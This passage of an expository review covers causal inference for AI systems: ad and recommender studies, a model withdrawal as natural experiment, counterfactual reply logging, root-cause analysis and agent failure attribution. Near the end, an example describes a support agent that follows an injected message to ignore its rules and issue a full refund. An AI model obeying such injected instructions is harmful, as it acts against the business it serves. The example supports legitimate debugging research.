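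Eckles and Bakshy caution against extending their result to new or rare behaviors. More than 58% of the cases in which people saw a friend's link came from the most popular tenth of websites, where many users had a history of sharing. For an unfamiliar website, nearly everyone's count of past shares is zero, so the most useful variable cannot distinguish between users. Logs of new chatbot users similarly lack a record of earlier distress. A company comparing two versions of a model among existing users can, however, adjust for signs of distress in their earlier conversations, although those signs may partly reflect what the old model did.

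The advertising study also included earlier purchases, but data on past behavior was not enough there. One likely reason is that the ad system chose users based on information missing from the log. Another is that the effect was small. If confounding makes every risk ratio look 20% larger, a true ratio of 6.8 becomes 8.2, which leads to much the same conclusion. But a true ratio of 1.05 becomes 1.26, so a 5% increase looks like a 26% increase. If a chatbot only slightly raises the risk of a common problem such as loneliness, the error will be closer to the one in the advertising study.

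The choice of measure can also make an error look large or small. Without adjustment, Eckles and Bakshy's observational estimate of the ratio was 320% too high, but their estimate of the increase in the probability of sharing was only 13% too high (0.126 percentage points instead of 0.111). Both errors come from underestimating how often people would have shared the link without seeing their friend's post. The ratio magnifies the error because it divides by that very small probability.

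### Separating recommendations from preferences

Recommendation systems raise a similar question about how much of what people do they would have done without the system. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, studied clicks on Amazon's product recommendations. Someone who clicks from a hat page to a recommended pair of gloves may already have been shopping for winter clothes, and might have found the gloves through a search.

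The researchers looked for products whose direct traffic suddenly surged while direct traffic to the products recommended beside them did not. If a television program sends thousands of people to a page that sells a hat and recommends gloves, without creating any interest in gloves, the recommendation probably caused the additional clicks on the gloves. The logs covered 2.1 million users over nine months and contained more than 4,000 products with such surges. The researchers estimated that at least 75% of clicks on these products' recommendations would probably have happened without the recommendations.

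This study had no experiment to check its estimate against. It assumes that the surge did not also change interest in the recommended product, and that people who arrive in a surge respond to recommendations much as other visitors do. People who come because of a television program may be less interested in buying anything. The estimate still shows why how often people follow a chatbot's suggestion is a poor measure of its influence, since some of them had decided what to do before they asked.

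Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used automated accounts to estimate what users would have watched if they had followed YouTube's recommendations. The bots first watched the same videos as real users, so that YouTube would treat them like those users. Some bots then continued to copy the user's choices, while others followed the recommendations according to fixed rules. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the real users had, and the difference was greatest for users who watched the most of it. This suggests that users' partisan viewing came more from their own preferences than from the recommendations.

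The bots can show what YouTube would recommend next, but not how a person would react, such as by becoming angrier or searching for similar videos. If earlier recommendations had shaped the users' preferences, that influence would already have been in the viewing histories the bots copied, and the study would have attributed it to the users' own preferences.

### What carries over to chatbots

The errors measured in the Facebook studies can't be used to correct estimates from chatbot data. Double machine learning overstated the median effect of ads on purchases by a factor of about five, but that doesn't justify dividing an apparent increase in harm from a chatbot by five. Confounding can even bias the estimate in the other direction, hiding harm if a chatbot's users are healthier or have more support than other people. The bias may also change when a news story or a price cut alters who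 signs up.

Chatbot companies also lack some of the data that made these comparisons possible. Advertisers place code on their websites that reports purchases to Facebook, including purchases by people who never saw the ad, but no similar code reports when a chatbot user has stopped seeing friends. The effects of a chatbot may also build up over many conversations, unlike sharing a link, which is a single act that Facebook records.

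A company can still test its own observational methods whenever it randomly assigns users to two versions of a model. It can estimate the difference as if it had only the logs, then compare that estimate with the experimental result. The test is useful only if it reproduces the selection in the real problem, for example by comparing people who chose to switch versions with people who did not. A method that succeeds on one question may also fail on another, as the two Facebook studies show.

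## Withdrawals, rollouts and the model's own randomness

A company can measure the bias in its own logs by assigning users to models at random, but outside researchers can't, and an incident may involve a model that nobody tested this way. Sometimes, though, a natural experiment changes people's exposure to a model or feature for reasons unrelated to their own choices. For example, a government may ban a model for a few weeks, or a company may release a feature in one country before another. Chatbots also generate each reply partly at random, so their replies vary even without such an event.

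### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released three days earlier. Access returned on July 1. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the gap to study whether the model helped programmers finish more work. The same design could also measure harm after a withdrawal.

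Hua collected pull requests from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A pull request proposes a change to a software project, and merging it adds the change to the project. Anthropic's programming tool can add a line that names the model involved. Hua used these lines to identify 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days, and a control group of 8,908 who had used an older model, Opus 4.8, but never Fable 5. The outcome was whether a pull request merged within seven days.

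On seven Wednesdays in July and August, 91.7% of pull requests naming the older model, Opus 4.8, merged within a week, compared with 89.2% of those naming Fable 5. When Hua compared pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the gap shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. Much of Opus 4.8's apparent lead came from differences in the developers and projects using each model.

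Following the same people over time controls for stable differences between them, but not for trends. The merge rate for everything the 297 developers submitted was 94.6% while they first had Fable 5, 91.8% during the suspension, and 90.5% after access returned. Read causally, these figures would mean that losing the model lowered the rate by 2.8 points and regaining it lowered the rate by another 1.3. A gradual decline unrelated to Fable 5 would explain both changes.

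To remove such trends, Hua subtracted the control group's change from the change among Fable 5 users. This is difference-in-differences, the method used in the study of Reddit posts about Replika. If the merge rate fell by 3 percentage points among Fable 5 users and by 2 in the control group over the same dates, the estimated effect would be a loss of 1 percentage point. Nobody in Hua's study chose when the suspension would start, unlike Replika users, who chose when to start using the app and sometimes did so at a low point in their lives.

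Hua's regression extends this to several periods:

merged = developer effect + day effect + β₀·(before release) + β₁·(first access) + β₃·(access restored) + noise.

The three β terms apply only to Fable 5 users. The developer effect accounts for lasting differences between people, and the day effect accounts for changes that affect everyone on a given date. The suspension is the baseline, so β₁ and β₃ measure how much higher the merge rate was when developers had Fable 5 than during the suspension. Their average, Hua's main estimate, is 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 4.3. The data are compatible with a small loss, no effect, or a gain of up to about 4 points.

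As in the Replika study, the estimate is valid only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, an assumption called parallel trends. To violate it, something would have to affect Fable 5 users differently, starting around June 12 and stopping around July 1, so a hidden difference between the groups is not enough. As a check, Hua compared the two weeks before the release with the suspension, since nobody had Fable 5 in either period. Under parallel trends, the difference should be zero, and the estimate was −2.6 points (−6.2 to 1.1). The interval includes zero but is too wide to rule out a departure from parallel trends as large as the main estimate.

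The assumption clearly failed for another outcome, the number of pull requests opened per day. Fable 5 users opened 5.0 a day during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards, while the rate in a sample of the control group fell from 4.1 to 3.4. Hua attributes this drop to how the study sampled the control group. Subtracting the control group's change would have made Fable 5 appear to prevent a decline that its users were never going to have, so Hua did not rely on this comparison.

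### Little room to improve, and a partial return

Before the release, 92.7% of the affected developers' pull requests merged within a week, so even a perfect model could have raised that rate by at most 7.3 points. Merging is also a weak sign of quality. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developers who opened them merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. Hua also estimated the effect on merging within an hour, which had more room to rise, at 0.0 points (−5.8 to 5.8).

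A study of rare harm would have the opposite problem. If 1% of 297 people normally come to harm in a given period, researchers would expect about three cases, and a model that doubled the risk would add only about three more.

Many developers did not go back to Fable 5. It appeared in 82% of their pull requests during the first three days, 0.9% during the suspension, and 27% after access returned. Comparing those who went back with those who didn't would have reintroduced user selection, so Hua kept everyone in the affected group. The 1.4 points are therefore the effect of having access. Use averaged 54 percentage points higher over the two periods with access than during the suspension, so Hua divided the effect by 0.54 to estimate the effect of use, which gave 2.7 points per pull request (−2.6 to 8.0). As in the Facebook advertising experiments, this division assumes that access affects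 the outcome only through use.

The return was also more confounded than the withdrawal, because Anthropic released another model, Sonnet 5, on June 30, and until July 7 subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. The estimated effect from the period after the return alone is 8.5 points per pull request, with an interval from −6.3 to 23.4.

The suspension also changed which work entered the data. The share of these developers' pull requests with a line crediting Claude fell from 16.5% in the first three days to 6.7% during the suspension. If developers moved easier or harder tasks to other tools, the periods would differ in the kind of work as well as in the model. Hua repeated the analysis on all of their pull requests and got an estimate of 0.5 points (−2.3 to 3.3). But Fable 5 accounted for only 14% of those pull requests in the first period and 2% after the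 return, so this estimate would be close to zero even if the model helped.

Withdrawing a chatbot might not reverse its effects. Someone who lost touch with friends during months of heavy use is unlikely to rebuild those friendships in 19 days, and suddenly losing a companion could cause distress. A study of a withdrawal would measure these effects together with any benefit of stopping.

### A writing tool that reached Australia late

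In 2023, the petition site Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Writers in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access on October 2, and Australians got it eleven weeks later. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used Australia as the control group.

The researchers measured the effect of access to the tool, because writers chose whether to use it and software can't reliably detect AI-written text. Their estimates therefore average over people who used the tool and people who didn't. Using a classifier built for this tool, they estimate that AI generated more than half of the petitions written with access. The effect of access is the one that matters to a company deciding whether to offer such a tool.

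Access lengthened the median petition by about 54 words, from 110, and made petitions 23% more similar to one another. Independent raters also judged petitions from people with access better written and more persuasive. But the share that received a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points (−6.4 to 1.3), so there is no sign that the tool helped petitions succeed.

This result illustrates the difference between prediction and causation. Before the tool existed, a petition's length and vocabulary predicted its success. One possible reason is that committed campaigners both wrote more and promoted their petitions harder. If so, a tool that adds words without adding commitment would change the text without making the petition more likely to succeed. Corpus and colleagues similarly suggest that people may feel less ownership of a petition written by AI and share it less, but they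 did not test this explanation.

The researchers checked that Australian and other petitions had followed parallel trends before the release, and found that the trends were parallel again once Australia had the tool. The number of people writing petitions had not followed parallel trends, so the researchers used a forecasting model for that outcome. The eleven weeks contain 42,111 petitions, but these come from only four countries. An event that affected only Australia, such as a national vote, could have shifted the whole control group. Adding New Zealand and India as controls gave consistent results.

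Corpus and colleagues also followed 4,611 people who wrote more than one petition. Among those who had the tool only for their second petition, the odds of receiving a comment fell by 25% from the first petition to the second. The researchers present this as support for their main finding, but the odds also fell by 34% among people who had the tool both times and by 18%, though not significantly, among people who had it neither time. Because second petitions did worse whether or not access changed, this comparison is weak evidence of the tool's effect.

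### Updates that reach everyone at once

Many updates leave no comparison group. Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, points out that a company often gives a new version to all users on the same day, while it runs a marketing campaign and journalists cover the launch, so a jump in usage could come from any of these. The aim here is to measure what the update itself changed, whereas the invariance methods described earlier use an update to look for relationships that stay the same.

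Tribbia proposes comparing users of the same version. If an update improves programming more than fiction writing, programmers experience a larger change than novelists. Each user's exposure is the model's average quality across tasks, weighted by how often the user performed each task before the update. Using earlier habits keeps the measure from being affected by people moving towards the tasks that improved. In a study of harm, an update that altered replies to emotional messages would hardly affect programmers, who could serve as the comparison group. But the two groups would need to have followed the same trend without the update, and they would not have if, for example, Christmas were harder on people who confide in chatbots.

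Tribbia tested the method only on simulated data. The method recovered just 81% to 88% of a known effect on the number of days people used the service, because earlier habits were an imperfect measure of users' underlying preferences. It overstated another known effect, on how many users left, by 36%.

Another approach is to look for a sudden change in a trend. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, suspected that chatbots learn popular beliefs from people and repeat them back, which would gradually narrow the range of ideas people express. They analyzed WildChat, a log of about 838,000 conversations from a site that offered access to OpenAI's GPT models. They arranged the concepts in users' messages into a tree, from general to specific, and measured diversity as the typical distance between two randomly chosen concepts. Their main analysis covered concepts related to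 morality, politics or religion.

If the site switched versions at time s, the simplest model of the trend is

diversity = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − s) + noise.

Diversity changes at rate b before the switch and at rate b + c afterwards. Most confounders change smoothly, so a sudden bend on the day of the switch would suggest that the new version caused it. On the researchers' main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches they could test. But for the last GPT-3.5 switch, four of their six measures showed no significant change, and one of those four had an upward estimate. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures fell after updates, but only two fell significantly. Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage evidence and warn that time-varying confounders may remain.

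A smooth curve can also look like a bend. Suppose diversity rises for 60 days, levels off, and falls for the next 60 days. Straight lines through the two halves slope up and then down, so a test for a bend in the middle will find one even if nothing happened that day. Repeating the test on dates without an update would show how often this happens. Even if an update caused a bend, that wouldn't establish the feedback loop. A new version may attract different users or be useful for different tasks, and either could change the mix of ideas in people's messages.

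### Replies the model could have given

Because a chatbot generates replies partly at random, the same prompt can lead to a cold reply for one user and a warm reply for another. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, treat every reply as an experiment on one person. An ordinary log obscures these experiments because it doesn't record how likely each kind of reply was, which depends on the conversation and therefore on the user. The researchers propose also logging a reply that the system could have shown but didn't, and the probability of that reply relative to the one it showed.

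In the earlier example of resentful users, tone had no effect on distress, but distress followed 14% of cold replies and only 2.9% of warm ones. The gap arose because the model was cold to 80% of resentful users, who made up a fifth of all users, and to 10% of the others.

Now suppose that the company generates two replies to every prompt, independently of each other. It shows the user the first one and logs both. In 10,000 conversations, the expected results are:

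| Reply shown | Reply not shown | Conversations | Distressed next message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Cold | 1,360 | 18.9% |
| Cold | Warm | 1,040 | 7.5% |
| Warm | Cold | 1,040 | 7.5% |
| Warm | Warm | 6,560 | 2.2% |

The two middle rows give the correct answer, that tone has no effect. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A user's traits affect what the user writes, and so affect which pair of replies the model produces.
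2. Given a pair with one cold and one warm reply, only chance determines which came first. If a cold reply has probability q for that prompt, "cold then warm" and "warm then cold" both have probability q(1 − q).
3. Among these mixed pairs, people who saw the cold reply therefore have the same traits, on average, as people who saw the warm one. In the example, 31% of each group are resentful.
4. Any difference in outcomes beyond chance must be an effect of the reply.

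The analyst never needs to know who is resentful, but has to leave out pairs with two cold or two warm replies, because the user would have seen the same tone either way. Comparing the top row with the bottom row would bring back the confounding, since most users in the top row are resentful and almost none in the bottom row are.

If users can ask for another reply and the log keeps only the one they accepted, the reply recorded as "shown" depends partly on their choice and is no longer purely random.

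### Weighting one pair

The odds are not always even. Suppose a system prepares one cold and one warm reply to a message, then shows the cold one with probability p = 0.25. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by giving more weight to the rarer event. Let Y be 1 if the user's next message is distressed and 0 if it isn't. The conversation's score is

Y / p if the user saw the cold reply, and −Y / (1 − p) if the user saw the warm one.

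The table works this out for three kinds of user who might have received this pair.

| User | Score if shown cold (25% chance) | Score if shown warm (75% chance) | Average score | True effect of cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed only by the cold reply | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Distressed by either reply | 4 | −1.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Distressed by neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the user in the middle row, the average is 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1.33 = 0. The average score equals the true effect for every kind of user, so the average over many conversations estimates the average effect, whatever mixture of users they contain. We can't tell from a single score whether the cold reply caused that user's distress, because someone who saw the cold reply and became distressed scores 4 whether or not the warm reply would have prevented it.

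The odds of showing each reply must match how the system chose between the two. Athey and colleagues suggest recording the two replies' probabilities and dividing each by their sum. This is correct if the system fixes two candidates and then picks between them in proportion to their probabilities. If it generates two independent replies and shows the first, as in the resentful-user example, the odds are even no matter how probable each reply was.

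A company that stored only prompts and the replies it showed can estimate p, the probability of the kind of reply a user saw, by running the same model on the same prompt again. Athey and colleagues recommend repeating this until that kind of reply has come up a fixed number of times, such as five. If it takes 18 runs to get five cold replies, the weight is 18/5 = 3.6. A weight calculated this way can be too high or too low, but on average it is exactly 1/p. Estimating p from a fixed number of runs and then inverting it gives weights that are too large on average.

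Reruns have to use the same model version, full prompt and settings as the original conversation. Analysts can check this by comparing the reruns with the original replies. If each prompt in a group produces a cold reply in 30% of reruns, about 30% of the original replies to those prompts should also be cold.

An incident file that contains only distressed users supports a narrower conclusion. Suppose cold replies raise the risk of distress in the 2,080 mixed pairs from 5% to 10%. The file will then include about 104 people who saw the cold reply and 52 who saw the warm one. If the chance of a report doesn't depend on which reply people saw, this ratio correctly shows that cold replies doubled the risk. But the increase of five percentage points can't be calculated from the file, because it omits everyone who wasn't distressed. Athey and colleagues likewise warn that comparing shown and unshown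 content only among people with a given outcome gives a biased estimate of the effect.

### The effect of a reply, not of one feature

The estimate measures the effect of cold replies as this model writes them, including everything else that tends to accompany coldness. Suppose a cold tone by itself raises the risk of distress by 1 percentage point, and a short reply raises it by 3 points. In two-thirds of mixed pairs, the cold reply is short and the warm one long, and in the rest they are equally long. The method will then estimate an effect of

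1 + 3 × ⅔ = 3 points.

This is the right figure for a company that wants to know what would happen if it always showed the warmer of the two replies. But if the company rewrote its cold replies in a warmer tone without making them longer, it would remove only 1 of the 3 points. An analyst could separate the effect of tone from that of length by using only pairs of replies that differ in tone but have the same length. The replies in those pairs could still differ in ways nobody measured, such as how good the advice was.

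The estimate also applies only to conversations in which the model could plausibly have given either kind of reply. If the model is cold to every user who mentions a crisis, those users provide no mixed pairs, so we can't learn how a warmer reply would have affected them. Athey and colleagues recommend excluding conversations in which one kind of reply is almost certain, because a few very large weights would otherwise dominate the average.

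### A log, a small experiment and a simulator

Companies often have an enormous log in which users chose their own model, and can afford only a small experiment. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, show how to combine the two with a simulator, which runs any model on stored prompts. They split the value of a model into what it would write and how people would rate it:

value of model a on prompt x = average of r(x, m) over the replies m that model a writes to x.

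Here r(x, m) is the average rating that reply m to prompt x receives in the experiment. The replies come from the simulator.

Suppose half of all users prefer brief replies, but the log doesn't record who they are. One model always writes brief replies and another always writes long ones. Users mostly choose the model that suits them, so 80% of each model's logged ratings come from users who like its style. The experiment instead assigns the models at random. The table shows the share of good ratings.

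| Reply | From users who prefer brevity | From other users | In the experiment | In the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 90% | 50% | 70% | 82% |
| Long | 40% | 90% | 65% | 80% |

If the simulator shows that a third model writes briefly 60% of the time, that model's value is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 65% = 68%. The same calculation with the log's ratings gives 81%, no matter how large the log is.

For models in the experiment, averaging each one's ratings would also give an unbiased answer without a simulator. The simulator's advantage is that it can use a rating of one model's reply to inform the estimate for every model that might write something similar, so a small experiment can give more precise estimates. Jin and Syrgkanis prove their result for models in the experiment. The same reasoning extends to a new model, like the third one here, if it writes only the kinds of reply that people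 in the experiment rated.

The log can still help an analyst predict ratings. With only 20 ratings from the experiment, it is hard to learn which features of a reply people like. The analyst can find a rough pattern in a large log, then correct it with the experimental ratings. This can reduce random error, but the formula works without the log, and a badly biased log can make the estimate worse.

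Jin and Syrgkanis tested this using an AI judge's scores for summaries that 20 models wrote of 48 news articles. They resampled the scores to build an artificial log and an artificial experiment. Each method then recommended a model for each article. The table shows how much was lost by following these recommendations, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with always using the best one.

| Log entries | Experimental ratings | Experiment only | Log only | Both pooled |
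|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0123 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 or more | 0.0120 |

The log alone scored 0.0123 with 20,000 entries, whatever the size of the experiment. Pooling appears to help when there are only 20 experimental ratings, but not when there are 200. The apparent benefit is about as large as the difference between the experiment-only method's two results with 20 ratings, 0.0170 and 0.0140. That method ignores the log, so log size can't explain the difference, which is probably due to chance. The log alone did nearly as well as the pooled method, which suggests that confounding had little effect in this benchmark, though real users' choices could bias a log far more.

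The proof covers only single replies. It assumes that, given the prompt and the model, a user's hidden state has no further influence on what the model writes. This is plausible for one reply if the stored prompt contains everything the model received. The assumption fails from the second reply on, because the user's answers reflect the hidden state and shape what the model writes next.

The simulator can't solve this because it can rerun the model but not the person. The user's second logged message responds to a reply that a different model might never have given. Jin and Syrgkanis leave longer conversations to future work. To study harms that build up over many turns, such as dependence or delusion, a company would still have to randomly assign whole conversations, or whole users, to models and wait for the outcome.

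## Replaying transcripts and tracing failures in system logs

When a system fails, investigators can look for the cause in its logs, or rerun part of it with something changed. Engineers have tested log-based methods on server systems, where they can create a fault on purpose and check whether a method finds it. Rerunning suits AI models because a stored transcript often contains everything a model needs to repeat a step.

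### Tracing faults through server metrics

Many online services consist of microservices, small programs that each do one job, such as taking payments, and call one another over a network. When one breaks, those that depend on it may slow down or fail too. Monitoring software records metrics for each microservice, such as processor use and response time. Root cause analysis is the attempt to infer from these metrics which microservice failed first.

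In *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference*, Pham, Ha and Zhang (2024) first tested nine causal discovery methods on simulated systems with 10 and 50 variables. They calculated two F1 scores for each graph, one that ignores the direction of the arrows and one that counts a link as correct only if its arrow points the right way. The table averages the scores of five methods over three kinds of simulation.

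| Method | 10 variables, links only | 10 variables, with direction | 50 variables, links only | 50 variables, with direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| FCI | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| DirectLiNGAM | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Original LiNGAM | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Granger causality | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

Dividing the score that counts direction by the score that ignores it gives a rough estimate of the share of correct links that also had the correct direction. For PC on the smaller systems, this is about 62%. For the original LiNGAM, it is about a third, which is worse than guessing at random. More data helped in some cases. On one type of 10-variable system, FCI's score with direction rose from 0.25 to 0.5 as the record grew from 125 to 4,000 time points, but on one type of 50-variable system, longer records made little difference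 to most methods.

A typical method then looks for the faulty service by ranking the services by their position in the discovered graph, often with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. Pham and colleagues compared 21 root-cause methods on simulated data and on three demonstration systems, two online shops and a train booking site. They injected faults such as memory leaks and network delays into the demonstration systems, so they knew which service was responsible. A method's score is the chance that the faulty service is among the *k* services it ranks highest, averaged over *k* from 1 to 5. The table averages the scores over five kinds of fault.

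| Method | Online Boutique (12 services) | Sock Shop (15 services) | Train Ticket (64 services) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| PC graph and PageRank | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| FCI graph and PageRank | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| CausalRCA | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| NSigma | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| NSigma, failure time wrong by a minute | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| BARO | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
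| BARO, failure time wrong by a minute | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

Most methods built on a discovered graph did about as well as random choice. CausalRCA, which learns its graph with a neural network, was an exception, but it took 22 minutes per failure on Train Ticket. NSigma and BARO use no graph and took about a hundredth of a second. NSigma calculates how many standard deviations each metric moved after the failure began, and picks the service whose metric moved most as the likely cause. BARO does much the same with medians and interquartile ranges, which are less sensitive to extreme values, so an error in the failure time has little effect on its results. Pham also developed BARO and so has an interest in its score, but NSigma did almost as well when given the correct failure time.

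These simple rules probably work because the injected faults directly disturb the faulty service's own metrics, such as its processor use. The rules could fail when a problem grows as it spreads. For example, if a company changes one line of a chatbot's instructions and complaints triple, the largest change is in complaints, which are an effect. BARO also did slightly worse than random choice (0.22 against 0.30) on one type of 10-variable simulation, in which a fault changes a variable's probability distribution but doesn't necessarily cause a surge.

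### What later tests added

*Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (Pham, 2026) presents a public benchmark, RCAEval, and a new method, TORAI. TORAI groups services by how severe their symptoms are, then looks for causal relationships within each group, so it doesn't have to learn one graph of the whole system.

Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, ran 16 methods on 11 systems from three benchmarks, including RCAEval. They examined 23 cases in which one published method had a higher average score than another. In 15 cases, the lead was larger than its variation between systems, and 14 of those leads held on every system. Of the other eight leads, six reversed on at least one system. On several systems, a simple rule or one of the benchmark's own baselines beat every published method.

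The choice of input file also mattered. On Train Ticket, BARO scored 0.78 with a table of about 200 summary metrics but 0.26 with a table of more than 1,000 raw ones. With a newer version of one software library, CausalRCA crashed internally in all 30 test cases and returned the metrics in the order of the input columns, which looked like an ordinary ranking of suspected causes. An investigator can catch this error by shuffling the columns and checking whether the ranking changes.

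### Finding the decisive step in a transcript

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and can use tools such as web search. Several agents often share a task. Failure attribution means finding which agent, and which step, made a run fail. The standard test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs, 126 from automatically designed systems and 58 from a hand-designed one, described in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). For each run, human experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

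*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table of rankings. At step 16, another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in the table, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. The decisive error was at step 16, although the failure became visible only at step 19.

The definition is causal, but the experts applied it by reading the transcripts and agreeing on an answer, without any reruns. A method's accuracy therefore measures how often it agrees with the experts' judgment about what would have happened.

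*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked current models to name the decisive step directly. The table compares the models' results with random choice and with Wang and colleagues' method, CHIEF, when CHIEF is not given the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Automatic systems, agent | Automatic systems, step | Hand-designed system, agent | Hand-designed system, step |
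|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| CHIEF | 69% | 46% | 72% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

Judging from the percentages for the three prompted models, their test included only 28 of the hand-designed runs, so 39% and 36% differ by one run. On all 184 runs, Deng and colleagues' method, DeFA, identified the right agent in 72% of cases and the exact step in 53%. Steps are harder to find in the hand-designed system partly because its runs are longer, averaging 29 steps compared with 9.

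Accuracy at identifying the responsible agent can make a method look better than it is. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that one AI judge identified the right agent in 60% of the hand-designed runs but the right step in only 7%. These runs involve fewer than six agents on average, so a judge can often identify the right agent while choosing the wrong mistake.

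Scores are higher on Who&When Pro, a larger successor with errors that researchers inserted into runs. DeFA found the exact step of the error in 80% of 300 text transcripts. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out single-agent runs because methods already find nearly all of their errors. An inserted error may stand out more than a natural one, and metadata in the benchmark's files can also reveal where it is. The tests in *BLADE* (2026) use transcripts without this metadata.

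The position of the labels can also inflate scores. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied agents that handle airline and retail customers. A rule that always names the last step, without reading the transcript, was right 67% to 96% of the time on this data. Most of these agents had stopped too early and passed the customer to a human, and by convention the label then goes to the step where the agent gave up.

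To check which failures had a real turning point, Naagarajan and Streif replayed the agents' changes to the database and looked for the first change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the desired result. They found such a change in only 66 of 596 failures (11%). On these failures, the last-step rule did little better than chance. They therefore propose reporting how much a method outperforms the best rule based on position alone.

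### Generating a step again

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, tests steps by running them again. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent receives a message containing the instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent first looks up the order. It then decides to give the refund, issues it, and ends with a polite message to the customer. The method has five steps:

1. Record the run, including everything the model could see before each action.
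2. Keep the run unchanged up to a chosen step, and have the same model generate that step again.
3. Let the agent continue to the end, and repeat this many times.
4. Compare the share of bad outcomes with the original run.
5. Do this for every step, and choose the latest one at which a new draw still changes the outcome.

Suppose that the model decides to refund 40% of the time when it sees this message, and that it always carries out its decision.

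| Step generated again | Runs that end in a refund |
|---|---|
| Look up the order | 40% |
| Decide to refund | 40% |
| Issue the refund | 100% |
| Write the confirmation | 100% |

Rerunning the lookup also makes the model repeat the decision, which is the only reason the lookup seems to matter as much as the decision. Choosing the latest step that changes the outcome when rerun correctly identifies the decision as the cause.

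If the model obeyed the message every time, no new draw would change the outcome, and the method would find no cause. An investigator would have to edit the message instead, which Shah's software supports. The software can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result or switch to another model. Small effects are easy to miss. If the model decided to refund 95% of the time, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that 20 reruns would all end in a refund.

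Some failures require two errors, each at a different step. Suppose each error has a 30% chance of recurring when the model regenerates its step, regardless of whether the other recurs. Regenerating the first step also regenerates the second, so the failure recurs in only 9% of runs, a reduction of 91 percentage points. Regenerating only the second step keeps the first error, so the failure recurs in 30% of runs, a reduction of 70 points. The two reductions add up to 161 points, so they can't be treated as separate shares of the failure.

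Shah divides responsibility between the steps using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a step's contribution over the possible states of the other steps. Keeping the first error raises the failure rate from 9% to 30% if the second step is free to change, and from 30% to 100% if the second error is also kept. The first error's share is the average of these increases of 21 and 70 percentage points, or 45.5 points. The second error has the same share, so the two add up to 91 points. In a simulated test of this kind, Shah's estimates were 44 and 45 points.

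Shah validated the method only on simulated systems with known causes, and the demonstrations use imitation tools. To rerun an agent that sends real emails or moves real money, an investigator must first replace the tools it uses to do so. Models run on a provider's servers can also give different outputs for the same input, even at settings meant to remove randomness, so Shah's software reports how often a replay reproduces the original action.

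### Repairing a step

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) corrects steps instead of sampling them again. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes three small corrections, and the method works out what would have followed each one. It holds the step responsible if any correction turns failure into success, and keeps the successful correction that changes the least text. Unlike resampling, correcting a step can find a mistake that the model behind the run would make every time.

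Bonagiri and colleagues repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (43%) on mathematics, programming, web research and medical questions. For the web and medical questions, they had a language model predict whether the run would have succeeded instead of rerunning the corrected steps. They checked 30 repairs of each of these two kinds by hand and confirmed 91% of the web repairs and 86% of the medical ones.

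The prompt that requested corrections also contained the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered the repair rate by 21 percentage points on the web questions, where the method had repaired only 22% of failures, and by 6 points on the medical ones. A correction that includes the right answer can make a run succeed at almost any step. A successful repair therefore shows that changing that step could have prevented the failure, but not that the step contained the original mistake.

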